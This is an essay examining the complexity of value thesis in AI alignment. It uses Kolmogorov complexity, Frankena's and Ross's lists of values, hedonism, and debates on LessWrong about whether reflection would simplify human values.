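# The complexity of value: whether it comes from how many values we have or from how finely they are drawn

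## What the complexity of value thesis claims

The complexity of value thesis claims that a text describing everything that makes a future good would have to be long, and that nobody will find a short one that does the same job. The imagined reader follows instructions to the letter and has no human upbringing to fill the gaps, so the writer cannot fall back on "and so on" or "you know what I mean". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), argued for the thesis in essays from the late 2000s onward. He worried that people who build a powerful AI might give it a goal that fits in a sentence.

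There is less agreement about why a full description of human values would be long. Humans might care about many separate things, each needing its own entry, or about a few things, perhaps only one, that take pages to specify. Comparing these answers requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on the writer's prose style, and the theory of computation provides one.

### How to measure the length of a description

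The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object encoded as a string x is the length of the shortest program p, in a fixed programming language U, that outputs x and then halts, written U(p) = x. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

Three strings are each a million characters long. The first is "01" repeated, and a pro­gram of a few dozen characters, "print 01 five hundred thousand times", produces it. The second is the first million digits of pi. These look patternless, and a code that uses only how often each digit occurs needs more than three bits per digit, as Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. But a one-line formula, 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...), generates all of them. The third string records a million tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program for it is much shorter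 than "print" followed by all million characters.

Nearly all strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). But an object can look like a mass of unrelated detail and still come from a short program, as the digits of pi do.

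The measure seems to depend on the choice of programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose one person measures in Java and another in LISP. Somebody can write, once, a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. Any Java program then becomes a LISP program at the cost of adding the translator, whose length does not depend on what the program outputs. The same holds in the other direction, so the two measures differ by at most a constant C, whatever the string:

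|K_LISP(x) − K_Java(x)| ≤ C

The constant is negligible for very long strings, but it may not be for one particular object. Bédard concedes that it can be large, and Grünwald and Vitányi say that assigning a definite number to a single string is not very meaningful. Human value is a single object, so the caveat applies. Somebody could design a language with a built-in command GOOD that contained a full specification of human value. Value would take only four letters to specify in that language, but the translator from it to any other language would have to include the full specification. The claim that value is complex therefore makes sense only relative to a language that wasn't built around human concerns, such as Python.

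A related quantity, conditional complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the program also receives some other object y for free. The usual notation is K(x|y). If y is the record of a million coin tosses and x is the same record with every result reversed, K(x) is about a million bits but K(x|y) is tiny, because "reverse y" is enough. Free information never makes the task harder by more than a constant, since a program can ignore it. There is also a chain rule, which holds up to a small error term:

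K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x)

A description of two things together must be as long as a description of the first plus whatever the second adds for a reader who already has the first. A list of goods therefore needs a long description only to the extent that each new entry adds information that the earlier entries did not contain. A reader with a rich world-model, meaning a stock of concepts and beliefs with which to describe what exists, needs a shorter description than a reader who starts from nothing. The claim that value is complex even for somebody who already understands the world is therefore stronger than the claim that value is complex.

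None of this provides a way to measure how complex value is, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above some threshold, say a trillion bits. That longer program would itself be a description of the string, and for a large enough threshold it would be far shorter than the string's shortest possible description, which is a contradiction. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows that a computable procedure can approach the true figure from above, by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but not from below.

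Compression software can give a usable estimate of the complexity of a file on a disk, but human value presents a more basic obstacle because nobody has a string that encodes it. So the thesis rests on argument. A sceptic could in principle refute it by producing a short program and persuading people that the program captures what they care about. Its defenders have no equivalent demonstration, and the failure of every short proposal so far is weaker evidence.

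### The thesis and its truth condition

The fullest statement of the thesis is Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*, an article last revised in 2016 on the explanatory website Arbital. He imagines an AI that must be complete when its builders finish it and cannot observe humans or take their advice afterward. He argues that for such an AI to act even adequately, its preferences would have to contain a lot of information, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, and that an AI directly given a simple goal would not produce acceptable results.

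The older wording of *Complexity of value* on the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays, makes a slightly different claim, that human values themselves have high Kolmogorov complexity. This version concerns what people want rather than what an AI would have to want for things to go well. The entry acknowledges that one could coherently hold that only some human values matter morally, and that those form a tractable set. Human psychology would then be complicated, but the right goal for an AI might still be short.

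Yudkowsky also gives a truth condition, which is more hedged than the slogan. The thesis is true if, relative to workable and acceptable ways of building AI, there is no reliably knowable way to specify the AI's object-level preferences that has low algorithmic complexity and results in the AI achieving enough of the possible value. Object-level preferences are the goal itself, as opposed to a method for finding the goal.

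Yudkowsky uses "enough" to include outcomes that reach only 90 per cent, or even 20 per cent, of the possible value. He claims that a short goal may miss these as well as the best possible outcome.

Yudkowsky denies only that human value has a short description that is "workable and acceptable", because a short description that is neither might exist. A Turing machine (the simple abstract computer of computability theory) with perhaps 100 states might locate human value by re-running whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one came out close to humanity. The program would be short, but running it would take an absurd amount of computing power and do terrible things to the minds it created. Kolmogorov complexity ignores both running time and ethics, so if this machine is possible, the complexity of human value in the strict mathematical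 sense might be quite low.

The words "reliably knowable" mean that the truth condition would hold even if value were simple, provided nobody could tell the short formula for it apart from its rivals. One commenter on the article made a similar point, arguing that even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, people would still be in no position to commit themselves irrevocably to one concrete specification of that goal. The commenter also thought it unclear whether further degrees of complexity made any difference to policy. A reply in the same thread argued that they do for modest requests. If value is hard to specify even locally, then somebody who only wants an AI to paint all the cars pink must still find a way to stop it from filling galaxies with pink cars.

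The thesis also does not cover indirect specification, which means telling an AI how to find out what humans value instead of stating the values. Yudkowsky's short version of the thesis is that there is "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". When a reader asked what "meta" meant, he replied in a comment beneath Arbital's *Complexity of value* that he meant anything that adds a level of indirection. His first example was coherent extrapolated volition, his own proposal that an AI should work out what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer. His second was an AI that learns values from labelled examples and asks about any ambiguities it notices. His third was a "Do What I Mean" system, which models the minds and wishes of its users.

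An instruction of this sort might be short without being a counterexample. "Find out what these people value and pursue it" takes only a few words because most of the information is in the people. In the notation above, K(value) can be large while K(value | humans) is small. Arbital listed the problem of writing such a short instruction in a form that works as unsolved.

The complexity of value thesis builds on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence can pursue more or less any goal. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is brilliant at everything and whose only goal is to make paperclips. If orthogonality is true, intelligence alone will not make an AI good, so its builders have to do some work. The orthogonality thesis doesn't specify how much. If the right goal needed hardly more code than "make as much diamond as possible",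 builders could type it in, and the possibility of a paperclip maximiser would be no great worry. The complexity thesis adds that the work is considerable. On Yudkowsky's account, even an AI with no hostile inclinations would pose this problem, because niceness takes a lot of specifying.

He supports the claim with a comparison to factual reasoning. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit trees and to notice who was plotting against whom, and the same brains later worked out planetary motion and general relativity. He argues that this was possible because truth-finding has a compact core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Ethics, in his view, has no such core. An AI that gives good answers to moral problems A, B and C may therefore go wrong on a very different problem D, in a way that an AI trained on varied factual problems would not.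 The comparison explains the thesis well but does little to establish it, because the history of science gives us a reason to think that factual reasoning has a compact core but no evidence about whether ethics has one.

### Intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility

Yudkowsky divides the thesis into three propositions which, he says, would together imply it.

The intrinsic complexity of value is the claim that what we want an AI to achieve consists of many independent facts, and that no single computationally simple rule generates them. The chain rule gives "independent" a fairly exact sense, in which a fact adds to the total complexity if it still takes a long description to convey to a reader who knows all the others. The claim would hold whether the facts described a thousand different values or a thousand details of one.

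Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail. Yudkowsky's examples of such attempts are Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to increasing the compression of sensory information. The proposition is also that no simple instruction, even one not meant as a summary of value, will happen to steer an AI into very good outcomes.

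Yudkowsky admits that there is no central demonstration that all such proposals must fail, because there are too many of them and they differ too much. He relies instead on the counting argument as a general reason to expect failure. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no short description. His text says that fewer than 1 in 1024 could be compressed to 990 bytes, which is true, but the actual share is far smaller. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the share is around one in 2^80, or roughly one in 10^24. The "1024" in the text is probably 10^24 with the superscript formatting lost.

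Even with the larger figure, I doubt that the counting argument applies to human values, because it concerns strings picked at random, and evolution and culture did not produce human values that way.

The same counting argument would suggest that the digits of pi are incompressible, but a short program can generate them. If the shortest specification of value is 1,000 bytes long, it is incompressible by definition and the argument adds nothing. If a shorter one exists, we can't infer from typical strings how much shorter it is. Most of the support for incompressibility therefore has to come from the poor record of attempts to reduce value to something simpler.

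The third proposition, the fragility of value, is that a small error in the description loses most of the value. Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and an AI that receives only 950 bytes of it. The AI may deliver none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it, for instance because the missing 50 bytes held the requirement that somebody conscious experience the life. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling a friend's telephone number with nine of the ten digits correct, which does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to the friend. Its other example is a future that preserves every human value except novelty, in which people relive a single optimal experience for ever.

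The telephone number illustrates fragility better than complexity. Its ten digits carry about 33 bits, so it is extremely simple, yet it tolerates no errors. A photograph of a face takes up a long file, but most people will still recognise the face with a twentieth of the pixels corrupted. Fragility and length are separate properties, so an argument for one does not establish the other. The 1,000-byte figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, and a thousand bytes of English fills less than a page.

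### Frankena's list and the two reasons for complexity

For an intuition about why the description would be long, Yudkowsky turns to a list that the philosopher William Frankena published in 1973. It collects things that people seem to value intrinsically, which is to say for their own sake and not only for what they bring about. Lightly condensed, it runs:

- life, consciousness and activity
- health and strength
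- pleasures of all or certain kinds
- happiness and contentment
- truth
- knowledge, understanding and wisdom
- beauty and proportion in the things one contemplates
- aesthetic experience
- virtue
- love, friendship and cooperation
- a just distribution of goods and evils
- harmony in one's own life
- power and achievement
- self-expression
- freedom
- peace and security
- adventure and novelty
- a good reputation

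The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes Frankena's list as one of the most comprehensive ever suggested, and says that almost every philosopher who has addressed the question would find their answer represented in it. The list conspicuously omits the intrinsic value that some people now see in wilderness or in animal species. What to list separately is also a matter of choice. Frankena left out communion with God, which certain philosophers regard as the highest good, because he took it to fall under "knowledge" and "love". Hedonists would cut the list to pleasure alone, because they hold that pleasure is good, pain is bad, and everything else matters only through those.

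Yudkowsky draws two different reasons for complexity from the list.

One way human value is complex is that it has many items that do not seem to reduce to each other. People often try to reduce them, for example by saying that freedom is good only because it makes people happy. He replies by looking for a third option that produces happiness without freedom. An AI that cared only about happiness and had little power might well increase freedom a bit, since freedom tends to make humans happier. With much more power, it would find a far more effective method, such as creating a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would stop promoting freedom. If people object to that outcome, then they did not value freedom only as a means to happiness. The LessWrong Wiki adds an evolutionary reason to expect many irreducible values.

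The other is that many single items seem to have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones. Yudkowsky's example is "worthwhile happiness", which he thinks nobody could code by hand. Frankena's wording shows signs of the same problem. He writes of pleasures "of all or certain kinds" and true opinions "of various kinds", and a programmer would have to specify which kinds.

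In the form that Yudkowsky quotes, the list takes about 600 characters. That is shorter than the toy specification of 1,000 bytes, and it would fit easily on the single page of Python code that he says could not encode it. So the number of entries cannot by itself make a specification of these values long. The length comes from spelling out what a reader needs to apply the words, most of which an English-speaking adult already has. Extra entries matter to the extent that each one needs its own long definition.

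The thesis, as Yudkowsky states it, does not distinguish between having many values and having finely drawn ones. One value that takes a thousand pages to describe and a hundred values that take ten pages each have the same total length, and Kolmogorov complexity measures only total length.

### Resolution and scale

The second reason is that humans may have few values, but finely grained ones. "Granularity" is a natural word for this, but it covers two largely unrelated ideas.

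A value's resolution is how finely it distinguishes between cases. The rule "keep promises" has low resolution. A rule that treats promises differently if the promiser was under duress, the other person has since died, or both sides had forgotten the promise has higher resolution. A value's scale is the size and speed of the things it concerns, from atoms to galaxies. Both rules about promises have the same scale, that of people and the things they do over days and years.

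Scale and resolution can vary independently. An AI whose goal is to have as much diamond as possible works at a very small scale but with low resolution, because it checks only whether carbon atoms are bonded in the right way. A jeweller who grades stones by dozens of subtle differences in cut and colour works at a much larger scale and with much higher resolution.

They also differ in how they affect the length of a description. Finer distinctions lengthen it only if no short rule generates them. A hedonist who ranks futures by their total pleasure, down to the hundredth decimal place, draws very fine distinctions with a one-line rule. It is less obvious that scale adds any length. The LessWrong writer Q Home, who calls scale "level", has argued that the complexity of human value comes from a bias towards one scale of the world. Describing such a bias might take one line or a great many,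 depending on how hard it is to say where the favoured scale begins and ends.

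## The view that humans have many separate values

On this view, a full description of human value is long because humans have many separate values, and a reader who knows some of them cannot work out the rest. Yudkowsky gives a historical reason to expect this and a test for whether two values are really one. Moral philosophers have reached a similar view by thinking about duties and regret.

### How selection for reproduction produced many drives

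The historical argument, from Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), starts from the fact that natural selection has a single criterion, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. A gene spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it, whether through its bearer's own children or through those of relatives who also carry it. Other traits matter only through their effect on fitness, so an animal with steel skin but 1 per cent less reproductive capacity would lose out.

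Humans plainly want more than to reproduce, and they have invented contraception. Yet one might expect evolution to produce creatures that want only to reproduce. Such creatures would have sex only to conceive, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their prospects of having descendants. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren, and would kill themselves upon becoming a net burden.

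An animal whose only goal is to have descendants is possible in principle. Yudkowsky argues that it would eat because it would know that starving animals have no descendants, in reply to the common objection that it would starve without a separate drive to eat. It would explore its surroundings for the same reason, without a separate drive of curiosity. Separate drives therefore need a historical explanation.

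His explanation is that learning from reward came millions of years before long-range planning. No early brain could work out that sugary fruit in autumn turns into fat, that fat gets an animal through the winter, and that survivors mate in spring and have young in summer. But genes could build a brain that liked the taste of fruit, and then the animal only had to learn how to get more of it. The reward came soon after the behaviour and correlated, over a much longer span, with reproduction. Animals accumulated rewards of this kind for eating, building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex.

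When human ancestors later acquired a general ability to reason about consequences, they used it to pursue what they already found rewarding. An engineer would have replaced the old rewards with the single goal of fitness and stored "fatty food usually helps" as a fact that the creature could revise. Evolution can't redesign a whole system at once, and attaching planning to the old rewards was a much smaller change. Early humans who set out to maximise fitness would also have done it badly, because they lacked the necessary knowledge. The idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and biologists understood some major causes of reproductive success, such as reciprocal altruism, only in recent decades.

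Human drives persist even when they no longer help people reproduce. People seek out chocolate, sex with birth control and recordings of Bach. Yudkowsky writes that the single goal of reproduction splintered into "a thousand shards of desire", though the number is rhetorical, not a count.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What is human morals and metamorals?* objected that a system with many parts need not have many goals. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts, all of which served the aim of winning, and somebody who lost them could build an equivalent set from that aim alone. The commenter thought human values were implementation details of the same sort. Another participant replied by imagining a Deep Blue that enjoyed each of the 8,000 parts whether or not it won. Such a machine would have no reason to care what its programmers had wanted, and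 losing the parts would be a disaster for it. Humans are in much the same position, since we value many things whether or not they help us reproduce, so the reply seems right to me as an answer to anyone who would reduce human values to fitness.

The evolutionary account of human values does not rule out hedonism, the view that people value only pleasure for its own sake. A hedonist can accept this account and say that it explains why so many different things are pleasant. The account fits both hedonism and the view that humans have many separate values, because a taste for apples gets an animal to eat apples whether it values the apples themselves or the enjoyment.

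### Testing whether one value is a means to another

One test of the hedonist's claim, described on Arbital, is to imagine a happiness maximiser that gains power and drops freedom in favour of brains set to maximum happiness. Somebody who finds that outcome terrible cares about something other than happiness.

However, an observer might be reacting to the brains' lack of friendship, knowledge or any kind of activity rather than their lack of freedom. A fairer test of freedom would keep the other goods in place, as in a happy community with real friendships and real learning where a benevolent manager secretly steers every decision. If something still seems to be missing, freedom is a good candidate.

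In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross asked readers to imagine two states of the universe with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, but with people in one understanding the nature and laws of the universe far better. He thought the state with more understanding was obviously better. If he was right, knowledge has value beyond its contribution to pleasure, because the comparison holds pleasure fixed.

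Arbital's test gives the same result for knowledge and pleasure. A weak pleasure maximiser might pay for observatories, because people enjoy finding things out. A powerful one would notice that the enjoyment depends on the feeling of discovery, which it can produce without the discovery. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky describes a mind that feels it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, when it has done none of these things.

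The reduction fails in the other direction too. An agent that cared only about knowledge would keep its researchers cheerful only while cheerful people did better research. Once it could, it would replace them with unfeeling instruments that recorded everything. Yudkowsky also describes a similar case, an optimiser without consciousness that makes genuine discoveries which nobody enjoys, though he admits he does not know whether such a thing is possible.

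Showing that two values are irreducible does not show that humans have a long list of them. The condensed version of Frankena's list has 18 entries, which gives 306 possible claims of the form "people want this only for the sake of that". Even if all of these were false, freedom might still be a means to happiness, knowledge and achievement taken together. A complete test would remove each entry in turn while a powerful agent pursued all the others. Some entries would probably fail, because peace and security look largely like means to other things, and "truth" overlaps heavily with "knowledge". Testing values in pairs therefore provides good evidence that humans have several values, but weaker evidence that they have dozens.

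The test also relies on reactions to strange scenarios, and people may bring in assumptions that the scenario rules out. For example, a reader may dislike the secretly managed community because they assume no real manager would stay benevolent. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, has asked whether people's many apparent values would survive reflection.

### What happens if boredom is missing

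*Value is Fragile* also describes a future that lacks only novelty and repeats a single optimal experience for ever. Yudkowsky calls the missing value boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over.

The reason for the repetition is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a future consists of T moments, that the same experiences are available at each, and that the worth of the future is the sum

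v(e₁) + v(e₂) + ... + v(e_T)

where v(e) is the worth of an experience e. The way to get the highest total is to pick the experience with the highest v and repeat it T times, since any variety means accepting a lower score at some moment. It doesn't help to make v more detailed, as long as it scores each experience in isolation. Boredom makes the worth of an experience depend on what came before it, which no score of this form can do.

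Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent would not necessarily acquire boredom just because trying new things is useful, since useful exploration comes to an end. A gambler who wants only money will try several slot machines with different payouts to learn which is best, stop once further information is worth less than it costs, and then play the best machine forever. Humans, by contrast, want a small but steady amount of novelty for its own sake.

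Commenters on the essay disputed this. One suggested that evolution might more easily produce a creature that never stops exploring than one that explores efficiently and then stops. That would make boredom common among evolved minds, but not a consequence of their other values. Another asked how a paperclip maximiser could be dull if it had mastered space travel and the dismantling of planets. But such a maximiser would solve new problems only while doing so yielded more paperclips, and once they were solved it would have a great deal of repetitive manufacturing left to do. A further comment gave an evolved alien species a high chance of having analogues of pleasure and pain, a medium chance of human-style boredom and a low chance of a sense of humour. If these guesses are roughly right, real species could have some of these traits without the others, as one would expect if they were separate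 values.

The boredom case also concerns the combination rule, which turns several considerations into one verdict. If the worth of a future were the sum of 18 equally important parts, losing one would reduce it by less than 6 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks that losing boredom would destroy nearly all of it. Factors in a product behave this way, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. A future that scored 90 per cent on each of 18 factors would be worth only 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 per cent, of the best one. If values combine this way, having more of them makes a good future much harder to specify, because each is another thing to get wrong. Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin everything, so there may be others that a good future could do without.

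The research organisation Forethought has defended a related view, that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value. But its *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that very good futures are therefore unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Having many values narrows the range of very good futures, but the chance of reaching one also depends on how well people aim for it.

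Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) discusses proposals to pursue just one human value, and recommends that AI designers start from detailed learning of human values and refine the result by reflection. The longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, suggests that single-value proposals sound so reasonable, even if many values are necessary, because people imagining ways to achieve a goal search only among actions they already find acceptable.

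A person looking for ways to maximise happiness will think of better hospitals, shorter working hours and more time with friends. They won't consider putting electrodes in everybody's brain, because their other values rule that out before they rank the remaining options by happiness. Happiness then looks to them like a sufficient goal. This explains well how somebody with many values could come to believe that they have only one, but it gives no independent reason to think that the belief is false.

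### Duties, regret and distinct goods

Value pluralism has a longer history in moral philosophy, where its defenders usually begin with everyday obligations. Ross held that people have several basic duties and that none of them derives from the others. His list has seven:

- keeping promises
- making up for wrongs one has done
- returning kindnesses
- distributing happiness according to merit
- helping others
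- improving oneself
- not harming others

He called these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each settles what a person ought to do unless a weightier one opposes it.

Ross's main opponents held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, and that promises matter because keeping them generally does so. He asked them to suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all effects counted, including any loss of trust. If promises mattered only through their results, it would be right to break this one for the extra unit. Ross thought that hardly anyone would accept this. If he is right, a description of what humans care about must include duties as well as goods, and Frankena's list contains only goods.

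Michael Stocker used regret to argue for pluralism in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990). People sometimes choose the better of two options, know they chose correctly, and still reasonably regret what they gave up. Stocker thought that monists, who believe in only one intrinsic value, could not explain this. A person who takes twenty pounds instead of ten has no reason to miss the ten, because the twenty contains everything the ten offered. If all options differed only in their amount of one value, every correct choice would be like this. Where regret is rational, the rejected option must have offered something the better one lacked, and Stocker concluded that this was a different value.

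Thomas Hurka replied in *Monism, Pluralism, and Rational Regret* (1996) that a monist can regret losing a distinct good even when it is of the same kind as the good gained. For example, a lifeboat crew who could save either five strangers or one would rightly save the five and grieve for the sixth. Their grief makes sense without a second value. The sixth person's life had the same kind of value as the others, but it was a separate life, and saving the five did not preserve it.

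The reply clearly works when the goods belong to different people, but less clearly within one life. Someone who chooses a concert over an equally cheap but slightly less enjoyable evening of astronomy may feel some regret about missing the astronomy. A hedonist can say, following Hurka, that the pleasure of looking at Saturn was a distinct pleasure, which the concert did not include. But someone who chooses a large bowl of ice cream over a small one does not regret missing the small one, even though eating it would also have been a distinct event. The hedonist needs to explain this difference. If the explanation is that music and astronomy please people in different ways, then something matters besides the amount of pleasure. That could be a second value or a finer distinction within the first.

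So rational regret shows that the lost good was distinct, but Stocker needed it to show that the good was of a different kind. His argument still gives pluralism some support in cases like the concert, where more of the same does not make up for the loss. Ross's comparisons seem stronger to me because they vary one good while holding another fixed, and do not depend on how anyone feels after choosing.

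Hurka's reply also matters for how long a description of human values must be, because one entry covers a billion lives even if each life is a distinct good.

### What irreducibility leaves open

The arguments above make it likely that humans have more than one value. To show that most of the complexity comes from the number of values, a pluralist would also have to show that each value has a fairly short description. Ross recognised seven duties and four basic goods (virtue, pleasure, knowledge, and the distribution of pleasure according to virtue). Describing all eleven takes eleven times as much text as describing one, if the descriptions are equally long and share nothing. But a single description could be anything from a sentence to a thousand pages, so the length of the descriptions could easily matter more than their number.

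Yudkowsky's discussion of boredom suggests that each human value takes a long description. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he calls it a fool's errand to make a short list of the most important human qualities and then names three: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thinks that losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future, and that humans might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these three. None of them is easy to define. He points out that nobody would want to get bored with breathing, so a definition of boredom would have to specify which kinds of repetition should become boring, and a list of the other human values would not supply that detail.

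It is also unclear whether boredom is a separate value. Someone who believes that a good human life is the only value could say that variety is part of what makes a life good, and would reject the endlessly repeated experience as firmly as a pluralist would. The irreducibility test shows that a specification must mention variety, but not whether variety needs its own entry or belongs in the definition of something else, which is part of the problem of counting values.

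## The view that value is simple once we have reflected

Arguments for many separate values start from what people want now or how they judge imagined cases. A monist can accept this evidence and still predict that people who reflected longer, and learned where their reactions came from, would keep only one or two of the values behind those reactions. Hedonism is the best-developed account of which value would remain.

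### Pleasure as the only value

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that pain and pleasure alone determine what people ought to do. He listed seven respects in which pleasures differ, which makes his theory look less simple than it is. Intensity and duration measure the pleasure itself. Certainty and nearness concern how likely it is and how soon it comes. The rest cover the further pleasures and pains that follow from it and the number of people affected. Nearness drops out if, as Henry Sidgwick later held, a pleasure is worth the same whenever it comes, and everything else fits into one sum:

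V = Σ h(i, t), added up over every person i and every moment t

Here h(i, t) is how pleasant person i's experience is at moment t, with pain counted as negative. Someone unsure of the outcome maximises the expected value of V.

The formula is short only if h has a short definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony, which is about how many kinds of thing a theory postulates, from elegance, which is about how few and concise its basic principles are. Hedonism is as parsimonious as a theory of value can be. Kolmogorov complexity is closer to elegance, and a one-line formula with an undefined function could be very long once the function is written out.

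Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself, so they need to explain why other things on Frankena's list, such as knowledge, freedom and virtue, also seem good in themselves. Sidgwick gave an explanation in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He observed that all these things bring pleasure, and that people ordinarily esteem them roughly in proportion to how much they bring. Hardly anyone would still value a form of freedom that they knew did nothing for anybody's happiness. Knowledge impresses people most once somebody has put it to use, and they respect apparently useless research partly because such research has unexpectedly proved useful before.

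Sidgwick also thought that people who aim at pleasure all the time get less of it. Someone who keeps checking whether a friendship is enjoyable will probably enjoy it less than someone who simply cares about the friend. A hedonist would therefore advise most people to care about friends, work and truth for their own sake. Pluralists cite this same attitude as evidence for values other than pleasure.

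*Contra hard moral anti-realism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a modern version of this view in terms of valence, meaning how good or bad an experience feels. On this account, calculating how every act affects valence is a poor strategy because people have limited foresight. They instead follow rules of thumb that have reliably raised valence, and come to treat those rules as values.

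This gives hedonists a reply to Ross, who compared two universes with equal pleasure but unequal understanding. A habit of valuing understanding, formed over a lifetime in which understanding was useful, will persist even when Ross stipulates that it makes no difference in this case. Readers would prefer the universe with more understanding whether or not understanding had any value of its own.

But the explanation is less favourable to hedonism than it looks. Sidgwick's correlation could run the other way, since people enjoy getting what they already care about. A father is pleased when his daughter recovers from an illness because he wanted her to be well. And if friendship should stop being valued for its own sake because it began as a guide to pleasure, then so should pleasure, because it began as a guide to survival and reproduction. Hedonists need some reason why people who learned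 where both came from would still value pleasure for its own sake but not friendship.

### Whether evolved desires survive reflection

In *What's wrong with simplicity of value?* (2011), Wei Dai asked what would still hold after such a discovery. He took up a suggestion from Yvain, a pen name of Scott Alexander, that a person's actual values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases to each other until they fit.

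Evolution explains why people have many drives, but on this definition it does not follow that they have many values, because most of the drives could be mere behaviour that people would drop after enough thought. Dai argued that the evolutionary argument gives no reason to rule out simple values, and that someone who believes their own values are simple may be right, without claiming that value is simple. Arbital similarly concedes that nobody can definitely establish the complexity thesis without first settling on a metaethics, an account of what makes claims about value correct.

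One commenter asked whether Dai would discard boredom, sympathy for other conscious humans, or the desire not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent". Dai thought he might. He sometimes wished he got bored less easily. His dislike of a future without boredom seemed to come from an aversion to things that are too easy, and the only reason he could find for that aversion was a wish to signal that he likes a challenge. The longer he thought about sympathy, the less clear it was why he would keep it.

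He added that "discard" was the wrong word. In his view, reflection builds preferences out of raw intuitions, so a person needs a reason to create each value, not just the lack of a reason to drop it. Hedonism would have trouble meeting this standard, because the reason to create a preference for pleasure is presumably that pleasure seems good, and people who care about others can say the same of sympathy.

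Other participants doubted that reflection would remove so much. One pointed out that many values are self-defending. A mother who loves her children will avoid any reflection that might end with her not loving them, because that would be bad for the children. Somebody replied that beliefs can be self-defending too, and that this is a poor reason to keep them. The reply works if values are beliefs that could be false, but a mother who protects her love need not be mistaken about anything.

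A later comment suggested that reflection ranks desires more than it deletes them. The commenter approved of writing a novel more than of reading funny websites, but would not want to lose the taste for the websites, since there might be time for both. This kind of ranking keeps every desire and adds information about their order.

Dai also thought that reflection was more likely to drive people apart than bring them together. Somebody with a strong intuition that morality should be simple could end up with quite simple values, while a person who guards against simplification from the start could keep nearly all of their original values. If so, "human value" has no single complexity. Dai suggested that defenders of the thesis may have to fall back on the claim that people with simple values have plans that would be bad by the defenders' own standards. He questioned whether reflective equilibrium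 was well defined, and said that he was using it mainly as an example of what "actual values" might mean.

One reply was that the intuition in favour of simplicity might not survive reflection either, because the usual arguments for Occam's razor (the principle of preferring simpler theories) apply to facts and not to values. A simpler theory of the planets is more likely to be true, other things being equal, but someone who enjoys both music and astronomy doesn't become more likely to be right by giving one up. A moral realist, who believes there are facts about what is good, can still apply the razor to theories of those facts. Without realism, a preference for simple values seems to be another taste, which reflection might or might not preserve.

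A reader who settled on utilitarianism would still have choices to make. A commenter listed some of them: whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether storing a bigger number in a computer's register could make a being's pleasure more valuable, whether to maximise the total or the average, and how to compare infinite worlds. The commenter added that in the previous 60 years utilitarians had produced no theory precise enough to program. Dai answered that few of them had tried, and that the complexity of a precise utilitarianism differs from the complexity of a jumble of evolved drives. Arithmetic gives him some support, since twenty open questions with eight possible answers each would add only 60 bits to the formula, provided each answer can be stated briefly.

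The commenter cousin_it suggested that even an AI with a more modest goal than running the world, such as making a cheeseburger without wrecking the planet or killing the neighbour's dog for meat, would need to know a great deal about humans. Dai proposed a goal that penalises anything consequential crossing a geographical boundary, except for a cheeseburger. This seems to leave the difficulty of defining "consequential", since heat, air and radio waves constantly cross every boundary. He also argued that, more generally, failing to think of a simple goal is weak evidence that none exists. There are more than 10^240 programs of 100 bytes, and people have examined only a tiny fraction of the goals short enough to write by hand.

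### How general values replace particular ones

Dai left open how reflection would simplify anyone's values. *Value systematization* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a possible mechanism. Ngo defines value systematization as the process by which an agent comes to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a broader scope.

Ngo's model is the history of science. Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained many facts about animal behaviour as examples of traits that increase fitness. Scientists trade off simplicity against fit with the data. Ngo thinks that people reflecting on their values trade off simplicity against conservatism, by which he means preserving the values and goals one already has.

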